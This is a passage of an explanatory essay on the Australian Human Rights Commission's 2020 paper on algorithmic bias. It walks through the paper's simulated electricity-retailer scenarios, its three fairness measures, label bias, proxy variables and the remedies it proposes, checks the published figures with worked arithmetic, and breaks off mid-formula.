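# Edward Santow and the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2020 paper on algorithmic bias

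## The paper and its simulated electricity retailer

*Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (2020), by Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, is a technical paper about algorithmic bias, which is roughly error or unfairness in automated decisions that affects one group of people more than another. The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent statutory body and the country's national human rights institution, published it in November 2020 with four partner organisations. Edward Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, was one of its seven authors. The paper centres on an imaginary electricity company that uses a statistical model to choose its customers. The authors invented the customers, built a different inequality or defect into each of five scenarios, ran the model and measured which group lost out.

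### Who made it

Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches and designs what it calls ethical AI systems, did most of the technical work. In its case study *Australian Human Rights Commission*, Gradient Institute reports that it ran the simulations, wrote the technical content and worked closely with the Commission on the rest of the text. The Consumer Policy Research Centre, a think-tank, paid for some of the technical work. CHOICE, a consumer advocacy group, asked companies that sell consumer data, including Equifax and Experian, about buying a data set, but the companies did not disclose how they collect and compile the information. The fourth partner was Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

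Santow co-wrote the paper and wrote its foreword. The seven authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how they divided the work, but it would be a mistake to treat the simulation as Santow's own. A technical appendix describes the simulation's results, tools and methods as experimental and adds that the other partners do not endorse them, which is surprising in a document that carries five organisations' names.

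The paper had two external reviewers, the legal scholar Simon Rice and the computer scientist Toby Walsh. It is part of the Commission's Human Rights and Technology project, whose first publication for consultation was the *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* by Santow, Farthing and colleagues (2018). Walsh sat on the expert group that advised on that earlier paper, and Zoe Paleologos helped draft both. In the 2018 foreword, Santow thanked Data61 as one of the project's supporters (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2018). The wider project dealt with law and policy for new technology in general, while the 2020 paper uses numbers to work through one problem, algorithmic bias. In May 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission announced the project's final report, with 38 recommendations, in *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021).

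### Santow's argument, and a deliberately wide definition

Santow's foreword begins with AI's promise of better decisions. Governments were starting to use AI in welfare, policing and immigration, and companies were already using it to set prices, judge risk and identify their best customers. But a badly designed tool or the data behind it can skew the results, and the data may reproduce or deepen existing inequality. People then suffer unfair treatment, and sometimes unlawful discrimination, because of their race, age, sex or disability. Unless we understand and address that risk, Santow writes, "the promise of AI will be hollow". Companies therefore have a legal reason to act, and Santow adds that good businesses go beyond the legal minimum for ethical reasons and to protect their reputation. He is confident that rigorous design, testing and monitoring can avoid the problem. This goes slightly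 further than the simulation supports, since in one scenario the remedy for one kind of unfairness makes another kind worse.

The foreword calls algorithmic bias "a kind of error". In the body of the paper, Lattimore and colleagues define it more broadly, as outputs that show "erroneous or unjustified differential treatment between two groups". Because the treatment only has to be one or the other, a model that is right about nearly everyone can still count as biased if nothing justifies the difference in how it treats the two groups.

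It is also wider than unlawful discrimination. The four main Australian federal statutes here are the Racial Discrimination Act 1975, the Sex Discrimination Act 1984, the Disability Discrimination Act 1992 and the Age Discrimination Act 2004. Under these Acts, it can be unlawful to refuse someone goods or services, or to offer worse terms, on the basis of a protected attribute listed in them. *Direct discrimination* is less favourable treatment because of the attribute, as when a retailer turns an applicant down for being a woman. *Indirect discrimination* happens when a company applies an unreasonable rule to everybody and the rule disadvantages people who share an attribute. A retailer that refused anyone with a long break from paid work might indirectly discriminate against women.

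Some favourable treatment is lawful. A *special measure* favours a disadvantaged group to achieve substantive equality, meaning equality of opportunity and outcome. This differs from formal equality, which means treating everyone alike.

Poverty is not a protected attribute under federal discrimination law, so an electricity company does not break that law merely by avoiding poor customers. It may break the law if its rule is unreasonable and the people it excludes share a race or a sex.

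The paper defines algorithmic bias more widely than the law defines discrimination because unlawful discrimination is hard to prove. Proving it takes a detailed analysis of the facts of one case, and a group may suffer real unfairness that no member could establish in court. To bring a case at all, people would have to understand the basis of the decision, and often they do not know how a company made it. The paper also says that very few companies would want to be as unfair as they could get away with, but it offers no evidence for this, and a sceptic about corporate motives will not find it persuasive. I think a better and more practical argument for the wide definition is that engineers can measure a difference between groups before anyone uses the system, but they cannot tell from the same numbers whether a judge would find the rule reasonable.

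### The retailer and its model

The paper uses electricity as its example because everyone needs it and because some Australian retailers already run credit checks on applicants. In a competitive market, a retailer generally does not have to accept every applicant. A new company might offer low tariffs and look for customers who pay on time, deal with it online and seldom ring the call centre. Customers who fall behind cost it money because it has to chase or write off debts, arrange payment plans and meet its obligations towards people in hardship. The simulated company tries to predict which applicants will be profitable and offers them a contract at competitive rates. The paper states that it is not describing the conduct of any real retailer.

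For each scenario, Gradient Institute's program creates a fictional population. It gives each person *features*, such as income, age or browsing history, then uses some of these features plus random noise to determine whether the person is profitable. The noise represents what the retailer cannot observe, such as whether someone tends to pay bills on time or uses power mostly at peak hours. The causal links differ between scenarios. In the first, being an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person affects profitability only through income.

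Profitability is the *target*, which the model has to predict. The *label* is the value recorded for a past customer, profitable or not. Labels can be wrong, and in one scenario staff prejudice has distorted them.

The program then trains a logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple model for yes-or-no questions, normally on 10,000 records. (Runs with 20,000 and 50,000 gave the same results.) The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

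z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the applicant's features, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and p is the predicted chance that the applicant will be profitable. If z = 0, p is 0.5, and if z = 2, p is about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until p is high for records labelled "profitable" and low for the others, as far as the features allow. The retailer then compares a new applicant's p with an *acceptance threshold*. If the threshold were 0.6, an applicant with z = 2 would get an offer and one with z = 0 would not.

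A weight shows what the model relies on, not what causes profit. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of web searches for flu remedies, which help to predict who has flu, although stopping people from searching wouldn't cure them. For the same reason, deleting a protected attribute from the records may achieve little. Browsing history carries some information about a person's sex, so a model that isn't given people's sex can put weight on their browsing history instead. A feature used this way is called a *proxy variable*.

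The authors invented the data to protect privacy and to control which biases it contained. Real customer records may contain several kinds of bias at once, and nobody could say which of them had produced a given result, whereas a simulator lets its designers add one at a time. But the designers also had to choose how many people are profitable and how well the features predict profitability, which the authors admit would be hard to measure in reality. The simulation can therefore show how a bias works, but not how common or how large it is among actual retailers. Gradient Institute published the Python code under an open-source licence, as the repository listing *sim_algo_bias* at ecosyste.ms shows, so anyone can change the assumptions.

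The authors assume that an offer always benefits the applicant, even one who will turn out to be unprofitable. People without a competitive offer may settle for higher tariffs or poor service, and people who get one can decline it, though the authors concede that consumers may not have enough information to choose well. The assumption is plausible for electricity, because people have to buy it from someone and a cheaper bill is easier to pay. It fits lending less well, although the authors list mortgages among the other uses to which their findings apply. Someone who gets a loan and cannot repay it may be worse off than someone the bank refused. In the *Fairness Demo*, a separate online demonstration about loans, Gradient Institute treats the default rate among successful applicants as a matter of responsible lending, and so as a question of fairness in its own right.

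### Three ways to compare two groups

Lattimore and colleagues compare groups with three measures, one from each main family in the research literature. A *suitable* applicant is one who would be profitable if selected, and a group's *base rate* is the share of its members who are suitable.

- *Selection parity* holds when the model selects the same share of each group: P(selected) is equal across groups.
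- *Equal opportunity* holds when it selects the same share of the suitable people in each group: P(selected | suitable) is equal.
- *Precision parity* holds when the same share of the selected people in each group are suitable: P(suitable | selected) is equal.

The vertical bar means "given that". The second and third measures are easy to confuse because both concern people who are suitable and selected, but they divide by different totals. Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups:

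| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Selected applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Both suitable and selected | 45 | 24 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| Share of suitable people selected | 45/60 = 75% | 24/40 = 60% |
| Precision | 45/50 = 90% | 24/30 = 80% |

Group B does worse on all three. The authors treat such differences as signs of possible bias, not proof, and do not insist that a company close every gap.

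The three measures are not independent, and the reason is a matter of counting. Take the 24 people in group B who are both suitable and selected. One way to reach that number is to start from the 100 applicants, take the 30% whom the model selects, and then the 80% of those who are suitable. Another is to take the 40% who are suitable, and then the 60% of those whom the model selects. Both routes arrive at the same 24 people, so within any group

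selection rate × precision = base rate × share of suitable people selected,

or, in symbols, P(selected) × P(suitable | selected) = P(suitable) × P(selected | suitable). For group B that is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24.

If the selection rate, the precision and the share of suitable people selected are all the same in both groups, the identity implies that the base rates are the same too, provided the model selects at least some suitable people. A company therefore can't have parity on all three measures when the base rates differ, however good its model is. Rudzicz teaches the same impossibility for a closely related set of measures in *M57*, a module of a university data science course.

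The identity also clears up an ambiguity in the published results. Lattimore and colleagues report, for example, that the model selects Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants "25% less often" than others. That could mean 25 percentage points less or a quarter less. In the table above, group B's selection rate is 20 percentage points lower than group A's, but 40% lower in relative terms.

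The paper's published comparisons are relative differences, so "25% less often" means a rate three-quarters as high. A remedy that changes only the model's decisions cannot change who is suitable, so the ratio between the two groups' base rates must be the same before and after it. By the identity, that ratio equals the ratio of selection rates times the ratio of precisions, divided by the ratio of the shares of suitable people selected. Read as relative differences, the first scenario's figures give 0.75 × 0.92 / 0.96 = 0.719 before the remedy and 0.98 × 0.77 / 1.05 = 0.719 after it. The fifth scenario gives 1.06 both times. This agreement is closer than expected from figures rounded to whole percentages. Read as percentage points and combined with the first scenario's published accuracies, taken at face value, the figures would require about 105% of the selected customers in the advantaged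 group to be profitable, which is impossible.

### Where the inequality comes in

If the retailer's model selects more men than women, the fairness measures show the difference but not its cause. Lattimore and colleagues distinguish three possible causes. A *societal gap* (G1) exists whether or not anyone builds a model; for example, men may really be more profitable customers because they earn more. A *data gap* (G2) arises when the records are inaccurate, out of date, too few or unrepresentative, so that women look less profitable than they are. A *system gap* (G3) comes from the system's design, for instance when the model is too simple to pick up a pattern that holds for women but not for men. These gaps can add to one another, but a system gap can also work in the opposite direction, when designers deliberately adjust the decisions in favour of a group that society has disadvantaged.

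The paper says that algorithmic bias typically concerns the data and system gaps, and it uses the term "societal bias" for the societal gap. This is hard to reconcile with its own definition, under which an accurate model can be biased if the difference it produces has no justification. The paper's first scenario is about such a model. The three gaps are more useful for choosing a remedy than for deciding what to call the problem.

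The paper describes five remedies: collecting better data, preprocessing the data to mask or remove protected attributes, using a more complex model, modifying the system (for example, with a lower threshold for a disadvantaged group), and changing the target. Caetano and Simpson-Young also explain them for general readers in *5 ways to help prevent AI from deepening social inequality*. Which remedies can help depends on what causes the gap. Newer records may correct a model trained on outdated data about women's incomes, but they will not raise the income of anyone whose old records were accurate.

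## Two scenarios about race, with accurate data and with prejudiced records

In two of the five scenarios, the retailer's model selects fewer people of one race. In Scenario 1, Lattimore and colleagues train it on accurate records from a society where Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples have lower average incomes than other Australians. In Scenario 3, south-east Asian Australians are as profitable as anyone else, but prejudiced staff have distorted the records. A company could respond to either problem by lowering the acceptance threshold for the group selected less often, but the effects would be very different in the two scenarios.

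### Accurate records of unequal incomes

Scenario 1 starts from a real inequality. Lattimore and colleagues cite Weier and colleagues, who report that half of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples are under severe financial stress, compared with one in ten of the broader population. The simulated records are correct and the model fits them well, so there is a societal gap but no data gap or system gap.

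The model selects Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants 25% less often than others. It selects the suitable ones 4% less often, and those it selects are profitable 8% less often. The two smaller gaps appear even though the system has no fault, probably because fewer people in the poorer group earn far more than the model requires. Members of that group who get an offer are closer to the threshold on average, and predictions near the threshold are wrong more often.

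Lattimore and colleagues warn that the model could give Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants lower scores regardless of their income. This does not follow from their own assumptions, which are that the model includes each applicant's income and that race adds no further information about profit. A well-paid Aboriginal applicant should therefore not score below anyone else on the same pay. The warning does apply to a retailer without income data. Its model might use postcode instead, and a well-paid applicant from a poor suburb would then get a low score because of what the neighbours earn.

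The remedy is a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. Suppose other applicants need a predicted chance of 0.5 and members of this group need only 0.3 (both figures are invented). A chance of 0.3 corresponds to z = −0.85 and 0.5 to z = 0, so lowering the threshold has the same effect as adding 0.85 to the z of everyone in the group. The model still ranks the group's members in the same order, but the company accepts people further down the ranking.

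| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, relative to others | −25% | −2% |
| Share of suitable people selected, relative to others | −4% | +5% |
| Precision, relative to others | −8% | −23% |
| Accuracy of predictions for the group | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Selection is now almost equal, but the model is wrong about 21 people in 100 in the group instead of 13. Its accuracy for everyone else stays at 0.91, which suggests that decisions about them did not change. If so, the rise in the group's selection rate from 0.75 to 0.98 of the rate for others means that the company now offers the group roughly 31 more contracts for every 100 it offered before. The number of profitable customers among those selected rises by only about 9%, so at most nine or so of the 31 extra contracts go to profitable customers.

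Lattimore and colleagues expect the company to bear the cost. It would probably have to cancel the debts of customers who could not pay. Cancelling the debts matters to the applicants as well, because a cheap contract benefits them less if it ends in debt collection. The simulation cannot show how much the company would lose, since it classes customers only as profitable or unprofitable, without dollar amounts. It also does not show whether the company would raise prices to recover the money. Lattimore and colleagues concede that the disadvantaged group may gain at the expense of the advantaged one.

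They also suggest that such a system, alongside broader social measures, could reduce inequality over time. This is possible, but the simulation covers only one round of decisions, so it provides no evidence for this.

### Why equal selection lowers precision

An invented example shows where the conflict comes from. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B are suitable. At first the model works equally well for both groups. It selects 90% of the suitable applicants in each, and 90% of those it selects are suitable. The company then makes 200 more offers to group B, 30 of them to suitable applicants.

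| | Group A | Group B at first | Group B with 200 more offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Selected applicants | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Both suitable and selected | 540 | 360 | 390 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of suitable people selected | 90% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 65% |

A better model would hardly have helped. Only 40 suitable people in group B were still without an offer, so even if the company had found all of them, precision would have been 400 out of 600, or 67%. The company could instead have equalised selection by withdrawing 200 offers from group A. But the remaining 400 offers could have reached at most 400 of that group's 600 suitable people, so at least a third of them would have missed out, compared with a tenth in group B.

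When Lattimore and colleagues warn that improving one measure may worsen another, they cite a well-known theorem. It concerns a different set of measures from theirs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered methods that give each person a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the person has some property. In the retailer's case, the property is being profitable. They set three conditions:

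- *Calibration within groups*: among the people in each group who receive a given score, the share who have the property equals that score. Of the women with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70% are profitable, and the same goes for the men.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people without the property have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people with the property have the same average score in both groups.

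A method can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of suitable people in it. Let x be the average score of unsuitable people and y that of suitable people. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. With base rates of 60% and 40%, this gives

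0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every unsuitable person scores 0 and every suitable person scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the data come close to one of the two exceptions. The result covers yes-or-no decisions and human judges as well as algorithms.

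The theorem does not rule out the example's starting position, where the groups were equal on two of the retailer's measures, because its conditions also cover the unsuitable applicants. The model selected 15% of the unsuitable applicants in group A (60 of 400) but only about 7% of those in group B (40 of 600).

Kleinberg and colleagues discuss selection parity, which they call statistical parity, separately from the three conditions in their theorem. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same average. This point is closer to Scenario 1 than the theorem is. Perfect prediction is an exception to the theorem, but it would not help a retailer that wanted equal selection, because a flawless model would select 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which kind of fairness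 to give up.

### Prejudiced staff and the records they leave

In Scenario 3, any customer may run short of money and ring the call centre to ask for more time to pay, but staff refuse more often when they hear a south-east Asian accent or see a south-east Asian name. The customers they turn down pay late and incur fees, which makes them look less profitable in the company's data. Lattimore and colleagues chose south-east Asian customers for the scenario because of reports of increased racism during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also cite a US study by Feldberg and Kim, in which hotels generally gave white people better service by email than Black or Asian people.

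The paper calls this problem *label bias*. The label correctly records that the payments were late, but it is a misleading guide to how these customers would have paid if staff had treated them like everyone else. If staff carry on as before, the model's low predictions for south-east Asian applicants may well come true, so cleaning up the data is not enough.

The model has no record of race, but it has a proxy variable, which in practice could be postcode, occupation or browsing history. Training gives income a weight of 7.90 and the proxy a weight of −3.40. If the proxy were 1 for applicants with a south-east Asian background and 0 for others, that background would lower a z of 2 to −1.4 and the predicted chance of profitability from 88% to about 20%.

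With these weights, the model selects south-east Asian Australians 10% less often than others. The gap is only −1% on each of the other two measures, equal opportunity and precision. Accuracy is 0.93 for south-east Asian Australians and 0.94 for everyone else. A company that checked only whether its model was equally reliable for both groups would find no problem.

This is because the company has to use its records to decide who was suitable. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people in each group would be profitable under equal treatment, but staff prejudice has led to 60 of the suitable south-east Asian customers being labelled "unprofitable", so the records show 540. The model selects 540 people from this group, 486 of whom are labelled "profitable". By the records, it has found 90% of the suitable people with a precision of 90%, the same as in the other group. If 14 of the 60 mislabelled people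 are also among those selected, the model has actually found 500 of the 600 suitable people, or 83%. The company has turned away 100 good customers, but only 54 of them appear as errors in its test.

Selection parity is immune to this because it makes no use of the labels.

The published results fit this explanation. As in Scenario 1, the ratio between the two groups' base rates follows from the three relative gaps. Before the correction, the ratio is 0.90 × 0.99 / 0.99 = 0.90. After the simulation removes the label bias, the gaps are −1% for selection, zero for equal opportunity and +1% for precision, so the ratio is 0.99 × 1.01 / 1.00 = 1.00. The ratio changes here because the correction changes the labels, and therefore the number of people who count as suitable, whereas the lower threshold in Scenario 1 left the ratio unchanged.

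Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, found the same pattern with real data. They took student records in which men and women had similar results, treated these as the truth, and lowered the men's scores before converting them into passes and fails. They then tested models against both the original and the distorted labels. The choice of labels didn't affect the selection gap, but it changed accuracy and the gaps in error rates. Some of the best models on the original labels looked poor on the distorted ones, and several that looked good on the distorted labels were much less accurate on the original ones.

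Errors in the labels do not always hide unfairness. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model with equal error rates on faulty labels also selects the same share of truly suitable people from each group, if the labels are wrong equally often in both. That condition is not met in Scenario 3, because the staff refuse one group more than the other.

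False labels may be especially harmful when combined with a good proxy. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for disadvantaged groups in seven data sets, varied the strength of the proxies, and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. They concluded that label bias together with proxies can be a far more serious problem than having too few members of a group in the training data.

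### Correcting the label or changing the target

Lattimore and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with label bias, which a company can combine: reduce the prejudice, estimate its effect and correct for it, or find a label that the prejudice does not affect. The near-zero gaps at the end of Scenario 3 are not evidence that any of these works, because the designers had put the prejudice into the data themselves and could remove it, which a real retailer cannot do.

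Training and cultural change in the call centre would deal with the cause, but they would not repair the old records, and the company would have to wait for new ones.

To estimate the prejudice, the retailer could compare how staff responded to south-east Asian customers and to others who asked for the same help. This may reveal the average effect on a group without showing which individual labels are wrong. The paper gives the example of arrests for drug possession, which are a poor guide to drug use if police search minorities more often. Sewage contains traces of the drugs a whole community has taken, so researchers can partly measure the bias by comparing those traces with the arrest figures, though they can't tell who the users were.

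With such an estimate, the retailer could lower the threshold for south-east Asian applicants to offset the penalty in the model. The correction would be rough, because it would also help south-east Asian applicants whom the proxy had missed and who had suffered no penalty, and it would do nothing for other people marked down for living in the same postcodes.

If the company can't measure the prejudice, it can still ask how much of it would change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants in the US will reoffend. The data recorded new arrests rather than new offences, so the researchers assumed that an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, enough to make their rate equal to the recorded rate for Black defendants.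 The racial differences in the tool's errors then grew under most assumptions about which risk scores the uncaught offenders had. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to other faults in the data, for auditors who can see only people's group, outcome and decision.

Changing the target means predicting a different measure of profitability. Profitability is abstract, so a company has to choose something measurable to stand for it, and that measure may represent some groups less well than others. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of measuring creditworthiness by credit history, which disadvantages young people who have never had a loan. In Scenario 3 the retailer might predict whether customers eventually pay their bills in full, regardless of late fees. Staff decisions would probably affect that less, though a customer who had been refused help might still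 default. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, study the same mismatch between a recorded label and what it stands for, using synthetic health insurance data. Lattimore and colleagues admit that a company may have no data on a better target and no affordable way to get any.

A new target would help less in Scenario 1. Almost any measure of whether people pay for their electricity depends on income, so the gap would reappear.

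### Telling the two cases apart

A retailer that sees only a selection gap cannot know whether the gap reflects unequal incomes or false records. It could lower the threshold in either case. In Scenario 1, doing so compensates people for a disadvantage but makes the company's decisions less accurate. In Scenario 3, it corrects an error, and the company could gain customers it was wrong to reject. Removing the label bias in the simulation raises accuracy for south-east Asian Australians from 0.93 to 0.94.

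Mistaking either scenario for the other is costly. A company that blames its records when incomes really are unequal will expect the new customers to pay, and many won't. A company that mistakes prejudice for a real difference may reject the remedy as too expensive, especially if it tests a lower threshold on the same prejudiced labels, where many of the good customers it gained would count as losses. This happened in experiments by Legast and colleagues, where one of the methods that did best on the true labels looked poor on the distorted ones. The method changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one, much as separate thresholds would. When the researchers removed successful members of one group and unsuccessful members of the other from the data, instead of distorting the labels, the same method, set to equalise selection, created a new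 bias against the advantaged group.

The model's weights are a better clue to prejudice than the fairness measures. In Scenario 1, race affects profit only through income, so a model that knows people's incomes should put little or no weight on a proxy for race. In Scenario 3, race and income are unrelated, and the proxy gets a weight of −3.40 even though the model already includes income. Such a weight should prompt a company to examine how its staff treat people. It doesn't prove prejudice, because the groups might differ in something the company doesn't record, such as savings. The call centre's log of who asked for more time to pay, and who got it, would be much stronger evidence.

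## Three scenarios about sex and age, with outdated, scarce or missing data

A retailer's records can be misleading for reasons other than staff prejudice. In Scenario 2, the records are out of date and make women look less profitable than they now are. In Scenario 4, they include very few customers under 25. In Scenario 5, they include plenty of young customers, but the model has no information about anyone's age. Deleting a protected attribute reduces the bias in Scenario 2 but creates it in Scenario 5.

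### Old records of women customers

Lattimore and colleagues base Scenario 2 on the increase in women's opportunities in paid work. Half of the simulated customers are women. Salary doesn't depend on sex, but women more often take a long break from work, which affects how profitable a customer is. The model has each person's salary, sex and browsing history, but no information about career breaks. Being a woman therefore helps to predict low profit in the old records, and the model gives it a large negative weight. By the time the retailer uses the model, women have become as profitable as men.

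| Women compared with men | Old records | Old records without sex | Current records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −16% | −10% | −1% |
| Share of suitable people selected | −13% | −8% | 0 |
| Precision | +5% | +3% | +1% |

With the old records, the retailer turns away women who would have been good customers, so it loses money too. Accuracy is 0.93 for men but only 0.88 for women. The same problem makes precision higher for women. A woman needs a higher salary than a man to reach the threshold, so the women who do reach it are safer customers on average.

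The identity linking the three measures implies that the women's base rate is 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 times the men's in the three columns. The designers must therefore have tested all three models on present-day customers, among whom men and women are equally profitable. A real retailer that tested its model on the old records could easily miss the 13% gap, just as the retailer in Scenario 3 could miss the effect of staff prejudice.

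Many businesses would respond by deleting sex from the data. Researchers call this *fairness through unawareness*, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* describes it as the most basic fairness intervention. In Scenario 2, it closes a little over a third of the selection gap. The rest remains because the model then uses browsing history as a proxy for sex, with a weight of −2.88 against 5.77 for salary. Browsing history had almost no weight when the model included sex. Lattimore and colleagues cite a study that predicted people's sex from their web browsing with about 80% accuracy.

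Because the proxy is imperfect, some women avoid the penalty and some men who visit sites popular with women now receive it. Part of the improvement in the figures therefore comes from treating those men as badly as the old model treated women.

Retraining on current records works much better. Salary now has a weight of 7.68, compared with 0.32 for browsing history and −0.44 for being female. Accuracy for women rises to 0.93, the same as for men. But the result is this good only because the designers made men and women equally profitable in the present. The paper's text more cautiously describes the gap between men's and women's incomes as reduced, not closed. If women still earned less, part of the gap would remain, and the retailer would face the same choice as in Scenario 1.

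Discarding old data is often impractical because too few records may be left to train a good model for anyone, and it takes time to find out whether a new customer is profitable. The newest records are also not always the most representative. Lattimore and colleagues point out that data from 2020 could unfairly penalise people who lost their jobs in the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest that a company might instead keep its old data, model how the relationship has changed over time and adjust its decisions accordingly. This works only if the company gets the trend right. Recent records can still be useful for checking, since a few hundred customers might be too few to train on but enough to reveal a gap as large as 13%.

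### Too few young customers

In Scenario 4, a retailer that has mostly served older people wants younger customers and uses its existing model to choose them. Lattimore and colleagues' example of credit history also applies here. Having no credit history may be a sign of past money trouble in a 50-year-old but usually not in a 20-year-old. A model can learn the difference if its data includes people's ages and enough young people.

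Fewer than 100 of the 10,000 training records in this scenario, or less than 1%, are for young applicants. Training normally gives every record equal weight, so a model can do very well overall while being wrong about a small group. The model in this scenario is right about 94% of the training data but only 87% of young applicants. An overall score would hardly reveal the problem. If 99% of applicants were over 25 and the model was right about 94% of them, its accuracy for everyone would still be 93.9%.

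The model selects under-25s 23% more often than older people, which looks like favouritism, but it selects suitable under-25s 9% less often than suitable older people. The under-25s it selects are also profitable 2% more often than the older people it selects. The counts below are invented, but they reproduce all three gaps and come within a percentage point of the published accuracy for each group.

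| | Over 25 | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 690 |
| Selected applicants | 500 | 615 |
| Both suitable and selected | 470 | 590 |
| Suitable applicants turned away | 30 | 100 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 30 | 25 |

In this example, younger people get more offers because more of them are suitable, but they still get fewer than they should. Most of the model's mistakes about them are refusals of suitable customers, while its mistakes about older people are split equally between refusing suitable customers and accepting unsuitable ones. A company that checked only selection parity would have concluded that the model was unfair to older applicants rather than younger ones.

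The remedy is to collect more data on young people. Adding 900 records raises their share of the data to about a tenth and the model's accuracy for them from 87% to 90%. The extra records contain more information about how young customers behave, and they make errors on the group count for more in training. The improvement is modest for about ten times as many records, since the model is still wrong about 10 in 100 young people, compared with 5 in 100 older people. The paper publishes no fairness measures for the retrained model, so the effect on the 9% gap is unknown.

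Real companies may see even less benefit. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share of the training data is crucial to the results for that group in some cases and makes no difference in others. It proposes predicting which case applies by measuring how far the model's internal representation of the data separates the groups. It also warns that companies could use this finding as an excuse not to invest in data about marginalised groups.

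The simulator could simply generate records for 900 more young people from the same population, but a retailer learns whether a customer is profitable only by accepting that customer. To get more records, it could accept young people whom its model would reject or obtain data from elsewhere, though other companies' customers may differ from its own. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) examines the second option in intensive care, where it treats the task as choosing which outside sources, if any, to add in order to improve accuracy for one group of patients.

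Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to predict, before buying new data, how much it will help, and that it may cost more than the extra profit it brings. Collecting it also limits people's privacy, and the young people who give up theirs may not be the ones who later get a better offer.

A company could instead give the existing young records more weight. If 100 of 10,000 records were from young people, each would have to count 99 times as much as an older person's record for the two groups to have equal weight, so one very unusual young customer could distort the whole model. Whichever remedy it chooses, the company should compare the model with its current way of choosing customers. If the model is less accurate, Lattimore and colleagues would want other benefits, such as lower costs, to justify using it.

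### A mismatch between Scenarios 4 and 5

Lattimore and colleagues present Scenario 5 as the same situation as Scenario 4, except that the model has no information about age. The published figures do not fit this description. In Scenario 4, the identity implies that the base rate of suitability among under-25s is 1.23 × 1.02 / 0.91 = 1.38 times that of older people. In Scenario 5 the ratio is only 1.06, and they call the two groups' rates approximately similar. They also attribute the problem in Scenario 4 to the model's lack of young examples, not to any real difference in ability to pay.

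Rounding cannot explain the mismatch, because even the most favourable rounding leaves a ratio of at least 1.36 in one scenario and at most 1.08 in the other. The changes to the model cannot explain it either, because they do not affect who is suitable. The accuracies also suggest a mismatch, since the model classifies 94% of over-25s correctly in Scenario 4 but only 86% in Scenario 5, even after their ages are restored.

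So the two scenarios almost certainly tested different populations. The designers may have changed the simulation's settings, the young test group in Scenario 4 may have been so small that chance distorted its results, or the published figures may contain an error. Running Gradient Institute's public code and counting the suitable people in each age group should show which explanation is right. The code's listing on ecosyste.ms records no forks, which are copies that other developers make to change a program, so it gives no sign that anyone has reworked the code.

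The comparison within Scenario 5 is a safer way to measure the effect of removing age, because the ratio there is the same with and without age. It would be a mistake to subtract one scenario's results from the other's for this purpose.

### Taking age out of the model

Scenario 5 has ample records of both age groups, but the designers remove age and, they write, every proxy for it. In their diagram of the simulation, however, age affects income, which the model keeps. The paper first calls the result a data gap, because information is missing, and later a system gap.

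| Under-25s compared with over-25s | Without age | With age |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −18% | +5% |
| Share of suitable people selected | −9% | +6% |
| Precision | +18% | +7% |
| Accuracy for under-25s | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy for over-25s | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Without age, the model turns away too many good young customers and accepts too many unprofitable older ones. Lattimore and colleagues add that profits from young customers may cover the losses on older ones. They say the model makes these errors because older people's profitability depends closely on income, while young people's depends more on things the company cannot observe. But that should make the model less accurate for young people, and it is more accurate for them than for older people.

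A simpler explanation fits the figures better. Suppose that young people are usually profitable if they earn more than $40,000 and older people if they earn more than $60,000 (both numbers are invented). A model that doesn't use age needs one cut-off for everybody, perhaps $50,000. It rejects young people on $45,000 who would have paid their bills and accepts older people on $55,000 who will cost the company money. The young people it accepts earn well above $40,000, which is why precision for young people is so high.

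Giving the model people's ages lets it correct this. With a feature called *young*, which is 1 for under-25s and 0 for everyone else, the logistic regression becomes

z = b + w × income + c × young

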